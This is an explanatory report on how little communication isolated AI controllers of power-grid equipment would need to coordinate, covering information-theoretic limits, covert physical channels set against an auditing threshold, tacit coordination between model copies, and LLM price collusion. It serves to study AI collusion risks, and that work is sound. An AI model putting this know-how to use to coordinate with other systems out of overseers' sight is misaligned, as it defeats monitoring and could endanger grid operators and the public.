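If the agents choose all their own actions, they can produce any pattern without sending messages, because they can agree on it in advance. They need to communicate when outside events fix what one of them does. For example, a fault may leave the data centre's controller able to do only one job, and the battery's controller then has to pick a different one.

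Suppose outside events fix the first agent's action, X, and the second agent chooses its action, Y, after receiving a message. For the long-run frequencies of the pairs to match the required pattern, the message rate R, in bits per action, must satisfy

R ≥ I(X;Y)

and any rate above this limit is enough. I(X;Y) is the mutual information between the two actions, the same quantity that the Geneva traffic study calculated for pairs of road sensors. Its definition is

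I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x,y) is how often actions x and y occur together, and p(x)p(y) is how often they would occur together if the agents acted independently. The sum runs over all pairs of actions. If the actions are independent in the required pattern, every logarithm is zero and the agents need no messages.

One of the paper's examples has k tasks. Chance deals one task to the first agent, and the second must take one of the others, each equally often. Every permitted pair then has a probability of 1/(k(k − 1)), compared with 1/k² for independent choices. The ratio is k/(k − 1) for every pair, so the required rate is

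log₂( k / (k − 1) )

The required rate is one bit per assignment with two tasks, 0.15 bits with ten, and 0.014 bits with 100. It falls because two agents choosing at random from a long list rarely pick the same task, so messages have few clashes to prevent.

The next table compares several ways of dividing ten tasks over a channel that carries 5 bits per hour (illustrative).

| Method | Bits per assignment | Assignments per hour |
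|---|---|---|
| The first agent names its task | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| The second agent has a default task, and the first warns it of a clash | 0.47 | 11 |
| The limit found by Cuff and colleagues | 0.15 | 33 |
| The same limit, but allowing a clash in 5% of rounds | 0.024 | about 200 |
| No messages, with a clash in 10% of rounds | 0 | No limit |

The first agent can approach the 0.15-bit limit only if it knows a long run of its own assignments in advance and describes them all together. For a single assignment, the simplest reliable method is a one-bit warning.

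The last two rows of the table use an idea from *Remote Empirical Coordination* (Mylonakis, Stavrou and Skoglund, 2020), which lets the agents miss the required pattern by a set margin. In the ten-task example, tolerating a clash in one round out of twenty cuts the required rate to about a sixth. The paper also studies a second agent that learns about the first only from observers with noisy measurements. In that case, the agents cannot achieve some patterns at any rate. For example, if an observer sometimes mistakes one task for another, no amount of communication will prevent every clash.

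In larger groups, the amount of communication needed depends heavily on how the agents are linked. Cuff and colleagues considered k agents that must divide k tasks among themselves, one each, after the first agent's task is assigned at random. If the first agent can contact all the others directly, the total communication grows with the logarithm of k, and 100 agents need about 8 bits per round. If messages must pass down a line from one agent to the next, the total grows in proportion to k, and 100 agents need about 140 bits per round. A change in grid frequency resembles the first layout because it reaches every meter at once, while heat passing from one machine to its neighbour resembles the second.

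### When the actions must look random

Actions can match the required long-run frequencies and still come in an order that an observer could predict. Cuff and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard, strong coordination, under which a statistician who sees the whole sequence of actions cannot reliably tell it from random draws from the required pattern. They suggest that this standard matters when an opponent tries to anticipate a team's next move.

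Common randomness is data that both agents hold without exchanging messages, such as a shared random sequence or a public clock. It can greatly reduce the communication rate needed for strong coordination, but it does not reduce the rate needed to match frequencies. In the ten-task example, agents with no common randomness must communicate 1.85 bits per assignment. If they share at least 3.17 random bits per assignment, communicating 0.15 bits is enough. A channel that carries 5 bits per hour would therefore support about 3 assignments an hour without common randomness and about 33 with it.

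Shared random data reduces the number of bits the agents must send. The second agent's choice has to be random and still fit the first agent's task, and without shared random data, the message must supply much of the randomness that links the two choices. Shared data provides that randomness, so the message only has to correct the choices that would clash.

*Strong Coordination over a Line Network* (Bloch and Kliewer, 2013) extended this to three agents in a line, such as three guards patrolling a border. In the simplest scheme, each agent passes on a full description of all actions so far. For three agents dividing three tasks, the first link then carries 1.58 bits per round and the second 2.58. With enough common randomness, the second link needs only 0.58 bits. These figures are illustrative and come from the paper's formulas. Bloch and Kliewer also found that agents communicate less when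 their order in the line matches how their actions depend on one another.

If outside events don't determine any agent's action, common randomness can replace communication entirely. Cuff and colleagues showed that three isolated agents can each pick a different task at random from a list of any length if they share about 4.75 random bits per round.

### Reporting local conditions

A planner often needs to know something that only its partner can measure, such as the charge in a battery. For a quantity with bell-shaped variation, the number of bits per report is at least

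½ log₂(σ² / D)

where σ² is the variance of the quantity and D is the average squared error that the planner will accept. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the usual variation takes 3.3 bits, and each further halving of the error takes one more bit. Ten such readings an hour come to 33 bits, if the quantities are independent and each hour's value is unrelated to the last. Real conditions change gradually, which lowers the figure because the receiver can predict part of each report.

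Choosing what to report can save many more bits than rounding the numbers. Chu and Shen (2026) tested this with teams of language-model agents in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* In one task, the first agent knew an error code and the second had a manual that listed a yes-or-no decision for each of K codes. If the second agent writes without knowing the code, it must send roughly one bit per entry, or K bits in total. If the first agent sends the code, the exchange takes log₂ K bits for the code and one for the answer. For a manual of 1,024 entries, that is 11 bits instead of about 1,024. At 5 bits per hour, the 11 bits would take a little over two hours and the full manual about eight and a half days.

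The agents mostly achieved this saving. With a limit of 64 delivered tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), two sizes of Qwen3.5 answered all 100 cases correctly when the agent with the code wrote first. When the agent with the manual had to write first, they answered 74 correctly. However, a compact encoding of the manual removed the difference for tables of up to 64 entries. Asking first also requires a two-way channel.

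Summaries can omit facts that a joint decision needs. Chu and Shen give the example of one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one the warehouse sent. If each reports only its own estimate of the chance of a match, both will always report 50%, and the team learns nothing. One bit identifying the connector would settle the question. In a larger version of the task, teams that shared only probabilities got 44 of 60 cases right, while teams that forwarded the underlying facts got all 60. But when three agents had separate noisy readings of the same machine, sharing probabilities was enough. A short report is therefore safe only if the sender knows how the receiver will combine it with other evidence.

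Delivering enough bits did not guarantee success either. Given a complete table of 1,024 entries, the larger Qwen model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly until Chu and Shen allowed it more reasoning. Another model, Gemma, left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges. The limits from information theory are thus lower bounds on what a real pair of AI systems would have to send.

### Revising the plan

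Communicating a change that the systems foresaw takes few bits. If they share a numbered list of 1,024 possible changes, naming one takes 10 bits, or an hour and a quarter at 8 bits per hour. If a change isn't on the list because nobody foresaw it, one system has to describe it.

English text gives a convenient estimate of how many bits such a description needs. A thousand words is about 6,000 characters including spaces, or about 6,000 bits at one bit per character. Sending them takes 31 days at 8 bits per hour, the fastest rate between two neighbouring computers in the BitWhisper experiments, and 17 hours at 360 bits per hour.

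Recent estimates support Shannon's figure of one bit per character. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) measured how well a language model predicts text and found about 3.7 bits per token. At three to four characters per token, this is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) used a statistical method without a language model, on text reduced to 27 symbols, and estimated 0.77 bits per character for human prose and 0.74 for prose by GPT-5. At 0.74 bits per character, sending the thousand words at 8 bits per hour would take about 23 days instead of 31. To compress text this far, the sender and receiver need the same model for predicting it.

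Measurements of working multi-agent systems show how much language models write when nothing restricts them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, each of which had an average of about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial. A single agent took about 7 turns to finish a task, while teams whose members talked to each other directly or reported to a coordinator took 26 to 28. At 3.7 bits per token, 4,800 tokens contain about 18,000 bits. This is more than the agents sent each other, because it includes each agent's private reasoning.

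*MOC* (2026) reports token totals for teams of agents solving HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents wrote between 120,000 and 141,000 tokens, or about 730 to 860 per problem. At the same 3.7 bits per token, that is roughly 3,000 bits per problem, although program code may compress differently from prose. The agents read about five times as much as they wrote, mostly because they received the same material repeatedly, but repeated text does not have to be sent twice.

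The table gives the time each of these would take at four rates from the earlier sections. All the times are illustrative.

| Message | Bits | At 8 bits per hour | At 70 | At 360 | At 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-word revision | 300 | 38 hours | 4 hours | 50 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Team's writing on one HumanEval problem | 3,000 | 16 days | 43 hours | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 1,000-word plan | 6,000 | 31 days | 3.6 days | 17 hours | 4 hours |
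| Reasoning in one trial (Kim and colleagues) | 18,000 | 94 days | 11 days | 50 hours | 13 hours |

Two systems could send each other an estimated 70 bits per hour through a 10-megawatt swing on the British grid. That is enough to discuss a plan for the following month, but too slow to discuss one that has to be carried out within a few hours.

### What happens when agents write less

Much of what agents write to each other is unnecessary. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) cites one method that lets only new information spread through a debate, which cut token use by up to 94.5% with minimal loss of accuracy. Another method trained agents to be brief and cut token use by up to 88.5% on mathematical reasoning. As an illustration, a 94.5% reduction would shrink the 18,000 bits above to about 1,000, which would take less than three hours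 to send at 360 bits per hour and about five days at 8 bits per hour.

Removing links between agents also did little to reduce accuracy. In the *MOC* tests, accuracy stayed between 83% and 86% at three densities of links, a range of five problems out of 164, and the sparsest network tied for the best score. *TodyComm* (2026) limited each of six agents, some of them adversarial, to one or two links. Accuracy held steady or improved. With four adversarial agents, a limit of one link improved it substantially because fewer bad messages got through.

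These results are less relevant to isolated systems than they seem. On a benchmark such as HumanEval, every agent can read the whole problem and could often solve it alone, so losing a message has little effect. Two controllers on a power grid, however, each know things the other cannot observe. The connector test is closer to their situation, and agents in that test lost a quarter of the answers when they used the wrong kind of short message.

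Even unrestricted messages may not make a team good at planning. Kim and colleagues found that teams outperformed a single agent by up to 81% on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts. On a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to agents having to compress what they know into messages, and partly to coordination using up a fixed reasoning budget. These teams had ordinary text links, so a channel of a few bits per hour would presumably make the compression problem worse.

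Communication does help agents catch each other's mistakes. In the same study, teams whose members worked without communicating amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for teams with a coordinator that checked their work. Systems that save bits by not checking each other's progress would therefore be more likely to act on an error.

Group size adds to the problem. In software development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger groups as coordination came to dominate. Eight isolated controllers sharing a 70-bit-per-hour channel equally would each have less than 9 bits per hour.

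### Controlling a process that will not wait

Plans and reports can wait at the price of a later action. An unstable process cannot wait, because any deviation in it grows until something corrects it. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate of information needed to keep such a process under control. In the form that Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, credit to Nair and Evans, it reads

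R > Σ log₂|λ|

R is the number of bits that reach the controller in each time step. A mode is one of the independent patterns in which a linear process can deviate, and λ is the factor by which that deviation grows in one step without intervention. The sum includes only the unstable modes, those with |λ| ≥ 1.

*Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) explains the theorem as a comparison of two rates. In each step, the controller's uncertainty about the process grows by a factor of λ, and R bits can shrink it by a factor of at most 2^R. If 2^R is less than λ, the controller eventually loses track of the process.

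Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, give an example in which a deviation grows by half in each step and a random disturbance of up to 0.5 either way is added to it. Suppose the deviation starts between −2 and 2, and an observer sends the controller one bit giving its sign. If the deviation is positive, its next value will lie between −0.5 and 3.5 without a correction. The controller subtracts 1.5, which brings the range back to between −2 and 2, and the cycle can repeat forever. One bit per step is more than the theorem requires, which is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits.

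If a deviation doubles every minute, controlling it takes more than one bit per minute (log₂ 2 = 1), so the channel must carry more than 60 bits per hour. If it doubles every second, the channel must carry more than 3,600 bits per hour. Dividing 3,600 by a channel's rate in bits per hour gives a doubling time in seconds, and the channel can control only deviations that take longer than that to double.

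| Channel | Bits per hour | Doubling time must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring PCs, at best | 8 | 7.5 minutes |
| Air conditioner to PC | 40 | 90 seconds |
| British grid, 10 MW swing | 70 | 51 seconds |
| Old threshold for auditing | 360 | 10 seconds |
| British grid, 100 MW swing | 1,400 | 2.6 seconds |

The required rates for separate deviations add up, so two deviations that each double every minute need more than 120 bits per hour in total. Exceeding the minimum rate guarantees only that deviations stay bounded, and keeping them small takes more information.

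Very simple messages can reach the limit. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proved that a controller needs ⌊*a*⌋ + 1 possible messages per step, where *a* is the growth factor and ⌊*a*⌋ is *a* rounded down to a whole number. One bit per step is therefore enough for any growth factor below 2. This holds even if the process occasionally suffers a very large shock, because the observer can use some of its bits to report whether the deviation has left its expected range. At a growth factor of exactly 2, the observer needs three possible messages.

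Noise makes control harder than the channel's capacity suggests, because approaching capacity takes long messages and an unstable process drifts further while the controller waits for them. Sahai and Mitter showed that capacity is too optimistic a measure for some noisy channels and introduced a stricter one, anytime capacity, which also accounts for how quickly the chance of an error falls as the controller waits longer. Lost messages have a similar effect. In the setting Minero and colleagues studied, if a deviation doubles at each step and the channel loses more than a quarter of the messages, no message length can keep the average squared deviation bounded.

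Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti (2019), in *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels*, tested the theorem by balancing an 18-centimetre sheet of plywood upright with two small propellers. A tilt doubles in about a tenth of a second, so the theorem requires 10.56 bits per second, or about 38,000 per hour. With delays of at most 6 milliseconds, the sheet stayed upright even though the messages contained a measured 8.66 bits per second (31,000 per hour). This is consistent with the theorem because the sensor transmitted only when its estimate had drifted by a set amount, so the timing of each message supplied the missing information. Counting only the contents of messages can therefore underestimate the information they carry. Delay also greatly increased the number of bits needed, as each message had to grow from 1 bit to 7 when the delay rose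 to 15 milliseconds.

The theorem applies when one system can observe the process and a different one has to correct it. If both can measure the process, as any two controllers can measure grid frequency, neither needs a message to know the state of the process. Many shared processes are also stable. The temperature of an ordinary room drifts back towards that of its surroundings, so keeping it within bounds takes no communication.

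### One light bulb and a hundred prisoners

A well-known puzzle shows how much a group can do with a single shared bit if it agreed on a protocol beforehand. A warden keeps 100 prisoners in separate cells. Each day, the warden takes one prisoner, chosen at random, to a room with a light bulb, which the prisoner may switch on or off. The prisoners go free when one of them correctly announces that everyone has visited the room. They can make a plan before the first visit, but after that they can communicate only through the bulb.

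In the standard solution, the prisoners appoint one person as the counter. Each of the others turns the light on once, the first time they find it off, and otherwise leaves it alone. The counter turns the light off whenever it is on, and after doing so 99 times knows that everyone has been there. *Cheryl's Birthday* (2017) puts the expected time at 24.5 years. Adding up the waits gives a longer time, about 10,400 days or 28.5 years. Most of that is spent waiting for the counter, who has to return 99 times and takes 100 days on average each time.

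Some protocols are faster than the standard one. Majerech (2022), in *100 prisoners and a lightbulb*, reports that the solutions in published articles needed more than 3,850 visits on average, and that he reduced this to fewer than 3,390, or a little over nine years. Even prisoners who could talk freely would have to wait about 519 days on average for the last of them to visit the room. Having only the bulb to communicate with therefore makes the task take between six and seven times as long under Majerech's protocol, and 20 times as long under the standard one.

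The bulb carries at most one bit a day, or about 0.04 bits per hour. That is slower than nearly all the physical channels in the earlier sections, but it lets 100 people establish a fact that none of them could learn alone. The bulb stays as the last visitor left it, like a moved pallet in a warehouse, so it is a case of stigmergy. The protocol specifies almost everything else, including the roles, what the light means and when to stop.

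The prisoners' prior agreement also limits what they can do. They can count, but if the warden moved ten of them to another prison, the count would never finish, and they have no agreed way to report the change with the bulb. Nine years of visits could transmit at most about 3,400 bits, enough for a message of fewer than 600 words.

### The 2015 attack on Ukrainian utilities

The cyberattack that cut power in Ukraine on 23 December 2015 relied on far richer communication. According to a February 2016 alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, the attackers hit three regional electricity companies within 30 minutes of each other, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Several people operated the companies' equipment remotely during the attack, and ICS-CERT described their actions as coordinated, probably after extensive reconnaissance.

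The shared timing would have taken no more than about 14 bits, enough to name one half-hour in a year. But the attackers worked through remote connections, which let them see the effect of one action before choosing the next. As an illustration, a connection running at 100,000 bits per second, a modest rate for remote use of a computer screen, would have carried 360 million bits per hour, a million times the old threshold for auditing.

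But most of that traffic ran between the attackers and the equipment, and the alert does not measure how much the attackers communicated among themselves. AI systems that already control equipment at their own sites would not need the remote connections, only a way to communicate with each other. In half an hour, a channel of 360 bits per hour would carry 180 bits, or about 30 words of English.

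## How much communication can prior agreement or shared design replace?

Two systems that already hold the same numbered list of plans can settle on one by sending its number. A message of k bits selects one of 2^k plans, so 8 bits select one of 256. As an illustration, if each plan is 1,000 words long, or about 6,000 bits, the full list contains about 1.5 million bits that the systems don't have to send later. At 5 bits per hour, sending a plan's number would take a little over an hour and a half, while sending the plan itself would take 50 days.

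Each extra bit doubles the number of plans the systems can choose from, but somebody has to prepare those plans. Twenty bits could select one of a million plans, and few pairs of systems would have that many worth choosing between. With a short code, a single wrong bit can also select the wrong plan. If each bit of an 8-bit code has a 1% chance of arriving wrong, the receiver carries out the wrong plan about 8% of the time. A wrong number looks like any other number, so the receiver can't spot the error as it usually could in a garbled sentence.

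### Where a prepared list runs out

Plans depend on assumptions that can stop being true. Suppose a plan relies on 20 facts about equipment, staffing and schedules, and each has a 1% chance of changing in any week. After ten weeks, the chance that all 20 still hold is about 13%.

A plan can include branches for different conditions, but the systems must determine which branch applies. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 cases. If both systems can observe all ten, they need no messages. If the data centre observes five and the battery observes the other five, each may have to send five bits to be sure of following the same branch.

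An event that nobody foresaw has no number on the list, so one system has to describe it. At 5 bits per hour, even a 50-word description would take two and a half days.

Isolated systems could share a list because they exchanged it before they were isolated, or because a developer gave both the same material. Each might also work out the same plan independently, leaving no earlier message for an investigator to find.

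### Obvious choices and shared dice

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described how people can make the same choice without communicating. They look for an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. Two people who have to meet in Paris but haven't agreed where might both go to the Eiffel Tower.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize if they name the same number between 1 and 100. If they chose at random, they would match 1% of the time. But people often choose 1, 50 or 100. As an illustration, two people who each picked one of those three at random would match a third of the time.

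A focal point can therefore replace some or all of the 6.6 bits needed to specify one number out of 100. But it produces only the obvious number. If the data centre's AI system receives information that makes 37 the right choice, it still has to communicate that to the battery's system.

Focal points are also of little use when two systems must choose differently. If one must pick heads and the other tails, both can know that heads stands out without knowing which of them should pick it. Common randomness solves this, as it did for the isolated agents dividing tasks. The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in 1974 that players can link their choices by acting on signals from a common random source. Similarly, at a traffic light, one driver sees green and the other sees red, and each does best by obeying as long as the other does.

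Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, calculated how identical agents fare without such a signal. If N agents choose independently among K targets, all using the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different targets is at most

(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

If two agents each choose one of two targets independently and at random, the chance that they choose different targets is 50%. For ten agents and ten targets, the chance that all ten choose different targets is about 0.04%. Random data shared in advance, called common randomness, would let the agents avoid every collision, but it contains no information about what any agent has observed since.

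### Do copies of one model choose alike?

Two copies of an AI model have the same training, so they may reach the same answer without a list agreed in advance. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 16 language models and 301 people in November 2025, using 12 open questions such as "name any city in the world". In one version participants just answered, in another they had to match an unseen partner, and in a third they had to avoid a match. The table gives the measured share of pairs with the same answer.

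| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Most of the models' advantage over people at matching answers was there before they tried to match. Copies gave the same answer 58% of the time when they had no reason to match. Trying to match raised that by 14 percentage points, compared with 17 for people. The models did adjust their answers, though. When they only had to name a positive number, they answered 1 about 6% of the time, compared with 79% when they had to match.

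The same similarity made it hard for copies to differ. Copies often wrote in their reasoning that they should choose something obscure, but they still frequently chose the same obscure answer. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, matched its copy 93% of the time when told to differ. More randomness in the models' output helped copies differ but made them worse at matching. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised the rate of successful matches by less than 2 percentage points.

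Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their main group of models matched each other's answers about as well as people did on the Amsterdam questions but clearly less well on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer depended more on culture. Extra reasoning did not improve the results. One model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option, although Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the options.

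Choosing an option by its place in a list would be a problem for two isolated controllers. The controllers of a data centre and a battery have different sensors, instructions and records, so the first item on one's list may be the tenth on the other's. Ballestero and colleagues gave every participant the same question in nearly the same words, so their matching rates are probably higher than two such controllers would achieve. However, most of the models they tested are now old, and newer ones might match more often.

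### From a matching answer to a matching plan

A plan usually requires many matching choices. As an illustration, suppose a plan depended on ten separate choices. Two copies of the same model, matching at the 72% average for each choice, would match on all ten about 4% of the time. Two different models, at 52% per choice, would do so about 0.1% of the time.

Even a one-bit signal is useful only if both sides interpret it the same way. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a two-player game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch a lamp on or off. Bob sees only the lamp and guesses the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can instead give up 5 points to show Bob the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. Using the lamp scores better on average only if the chance that both players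 interpret it the same way is above 75%.

Models paired with other models scored well below 5. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro treated "on" as the natural signal for cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for dog. Gemini was consistent enough to succeed with its own copy, but GPT-5.2 was not. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was identical, it almost stopped paying to show the animal and switched the lamp on for both animals, so the lamp conveyed nothing. Even a perfect channel is useless in that case, and a dip in grid frequency would be just as useless to the battery without an agreed meaning.

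Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

Dividing work is harder still for identical agents. Yuan and colleagues had two copies of one model collect coloured balls. Only one copy could take a given ball at a time. The copies never finished in the time allowed when their output had no randomness. They chose the same ball, collided, changed their choices in the same way and collided again. Calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help, because the labels did not determine which copy should take which ball.

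The agents solved the problem by using a shared method of reasoning. Each agent first worked out what its role implied in the scene both could see, then whether the task required them to split up or act together. Across the ball game and two similar games, agents using this method succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict each other. The method is itself a prior agreement, since Yuan and colleagues gave it to both agents, and it relies on both seeing the same scene.

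The strongest evidence for long conditional plans comes from Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues' *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026). They gave recent models the rules of a cooperative game and up to two hours to write and test a program that could play it with an unknown partner. They then paired programs from separate runs. One game was Overcooked V2, in which two players share a kitchen and must prepare and deliver dishes.

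In one kitchen, agents trained through self-play averaged 145 points with their usual partner and −81 with a partner from another training run. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 with their usual partner and 172 with an unfamiliar one. Programs written by different companies' models also worked together. The programs only had to be compatible, which is easier than matching on every choice. Weaker models' programs did worse, and in another kitchen even Claude Opus 5's programs fell from 209 points with their usual partners to 120 with unfamiliar ones.

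Chirra and colleagues also used Hanabi to measure what an explicit prior agreement adds. In this card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints, and a perfect score is 25. The partner was a bot that follows a written set of conventions popular with human players.

| Author of the program | Without the written conventions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.4 | 18.5 |
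| Claude Opus 5 | 12.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.1 | 20.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.9 | 20.3 |

The bot scored 21.1 with a copy of itself, so a short document closed most of the gap without the partners practicing together. Conventions help much less with a partner that may not follow them. When the partners were bots trained on records of human games, the same document raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 17.0 to 17.9 but lowered Claude Fable 5.1's from 19.3 to 18.2.

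These results show that separately written plans can fit together much better than the lamp game suggests. But the models had exact rules and could test their programs in a simulation of the game. Some of the programs also monitored their partners, detected when a convention was failing and switched to another. Two controllers that could detect each other only through faint changes in a shared quantity would have far less information about each other.

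### Prices as messages

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs in a market could reach prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages or agreeing on a plan beforehand. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run value of each action. They did, however, have a long training period in which each responded to the other's prices.

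Language models can reach high prices without that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two models set prices for competing firms. They instructed each model to maximize long-term profit and did not mention cooperation. The models could communicate only through their prices, yet those prices quickly settled above the competitive level. A 2026 revision of the paper found the same with GPT-5.2.

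Small changes in the wording of the instructions changed how high prices went. Prices stayed high partly because the models reasoned about avoiding a price war. Fish and colleagues tested this by returning a simulation to an earlier point and replacing the model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The model then set higher prices. The models had made no agreement, but they started with similar ideas about how competitors behave, and each could infer from the other's latest price whether it was still avoiding price cuts.

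Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that such results depend on the sellers being alike. They ran pricing experiments, mainly with models based on DeepSeek-R1, and varied the sellers' patience, data, size and number.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
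| Two models, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| One language model and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Fish and colleagues found that high prices survived when firms used different pricing agents. This partly conflicts with the results of Keppo and colleagues, and the kind of difference seems to matter. Keppo and colleagues found that a gap in model size did not disrupt coordination, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed, but a gap in patience or data did.

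There is also some evidence from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which profit margins rose when both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This fits the idea that the programs were responding to each other, but it doesn't show how.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that antitrust law mostly targets agreements. In one US case, sellers of posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote software to apply them, so the programs had nothing to negotiate. Programs that learn independently are harder for the law to address because they can arrive at high prices without any agreement.

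### Bid digits and the phase of the moon

Human bidders have used prices as explicit signals. In the 1990s, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned radio licences for many areas simultaneously, and bidding on every licence stayed open until nobody wanted to raise any bid. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how some bidders made the last digits of a bid the number of another market. This could tell a rival which licences to leave alone.

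The last three digits of a bid can carry at most about 10 bits, and changing them barely affected the price. The bidders used the FCC's own market numbers as a code, so they didn't need a private one. Both firms already knew which licences they were fighting over and what a threat would look like, so the digits didn't have to convey that.

The published version of *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* reports that only a small fraction of bidders commonly signalled in this way or with retaliatory bids. Those few took over 40% of the spectrum on offer, at significantly lower prices than their rivals paid. Prices differed little between markets with and without signals, so the signals may not explain the whole discount. The FCC later limited bidders to nine fixed increases, so the size of one bid could convey at most about 3.2 bits, but a rival could still understand a retaliatory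 bid.

American makers of heavy electrical equipment needed even less signalling in the 1950s. Their executives met in hotels and at conventions to fix prices and divide up contracts. Time's *The Great Conspiracy* describes their "phase of the moon" system, in which the companies took turns submitting the low bid. Each company knew from the schedule when its turn came.

With four companies, naming the winner takes 2 bits per contract, so a schedule covering an illustrative 100 contracts replaces 200 bits of messages that they would otherwise send as contracts came up. The schedule moved this communication earlier rather than eliminating it, since the executives had already exchanged far more than 200 bits in their meetings, some of which they attended under assumed names, according to Time's *Best Way Out*.

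The companies could also check on each other. A company that bid low out of turn could not hide it because, as Reason's *The Great Electrical Equipment Conspiracy* points out, opening the sealed bids revealed any price cut to the whole industry.

### Repeated play and one-time actions

The participants in each of these markets sent no messages, but they still communicated because they learned from one another's public actions. A seller that chooses among 100 price levels can convey up to 6.6 bits per round, or about 6,600 bits in 1,000 rounds. Sending that much would take about four days through the 70-bit-per-hour grid channel, or nearly eight weeks at 5 bits per hour (illustrative). Real prices convey much less because most are predictable, but a few hundred bits may be enough to establish a pattern.

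The experiments support this reading. When Keppo and colleagues gave one seller less data about past prices, the price increase fell from 22% to 7%. If most of the coordination came from shared design, reducing that data should have mattered less. *Institutional AI* (2026) also notes that the stability of high prices among Q-learning programs depends on timing and on what each program can observe.

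Controllers get no such practice at a rare physical action. A seller that misjudges its rival loses a little profit and adjusts in the next round, but two controllers that are supposed to act together once must succeed on their first attempt. The identical agents in the ball game collided on their first attempts.

A cautious system also needs more confidence when the stakes are high. If copies match 72% of the time, joint action is worthwhile only when the loss from failure is less than about 2.6 times the gain from success. For two different models, which match 52% of the time, the limit is about 1.1 times. The general whose loss from attacking alone would be 50 times the gain from success needed to be 98% sure that the other would attack. Ballestero and colleagues' average rates are far below that, though copies might exceed it on a few very obvious questions. This calculation would not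 restrain a system that disregards losses from failure, and one controller acting alone might still do damage.

The contrast with markets is only partial, because controllers on a shared grid also interact every day. Each could learn from months of ordinary operation how the other tends to respond to a dip in frequency. This would help each predict the other's routine behaviour, but it would help little in predicting what the other would do in an emergency new to both, or whether it would take part in something harmful at all.
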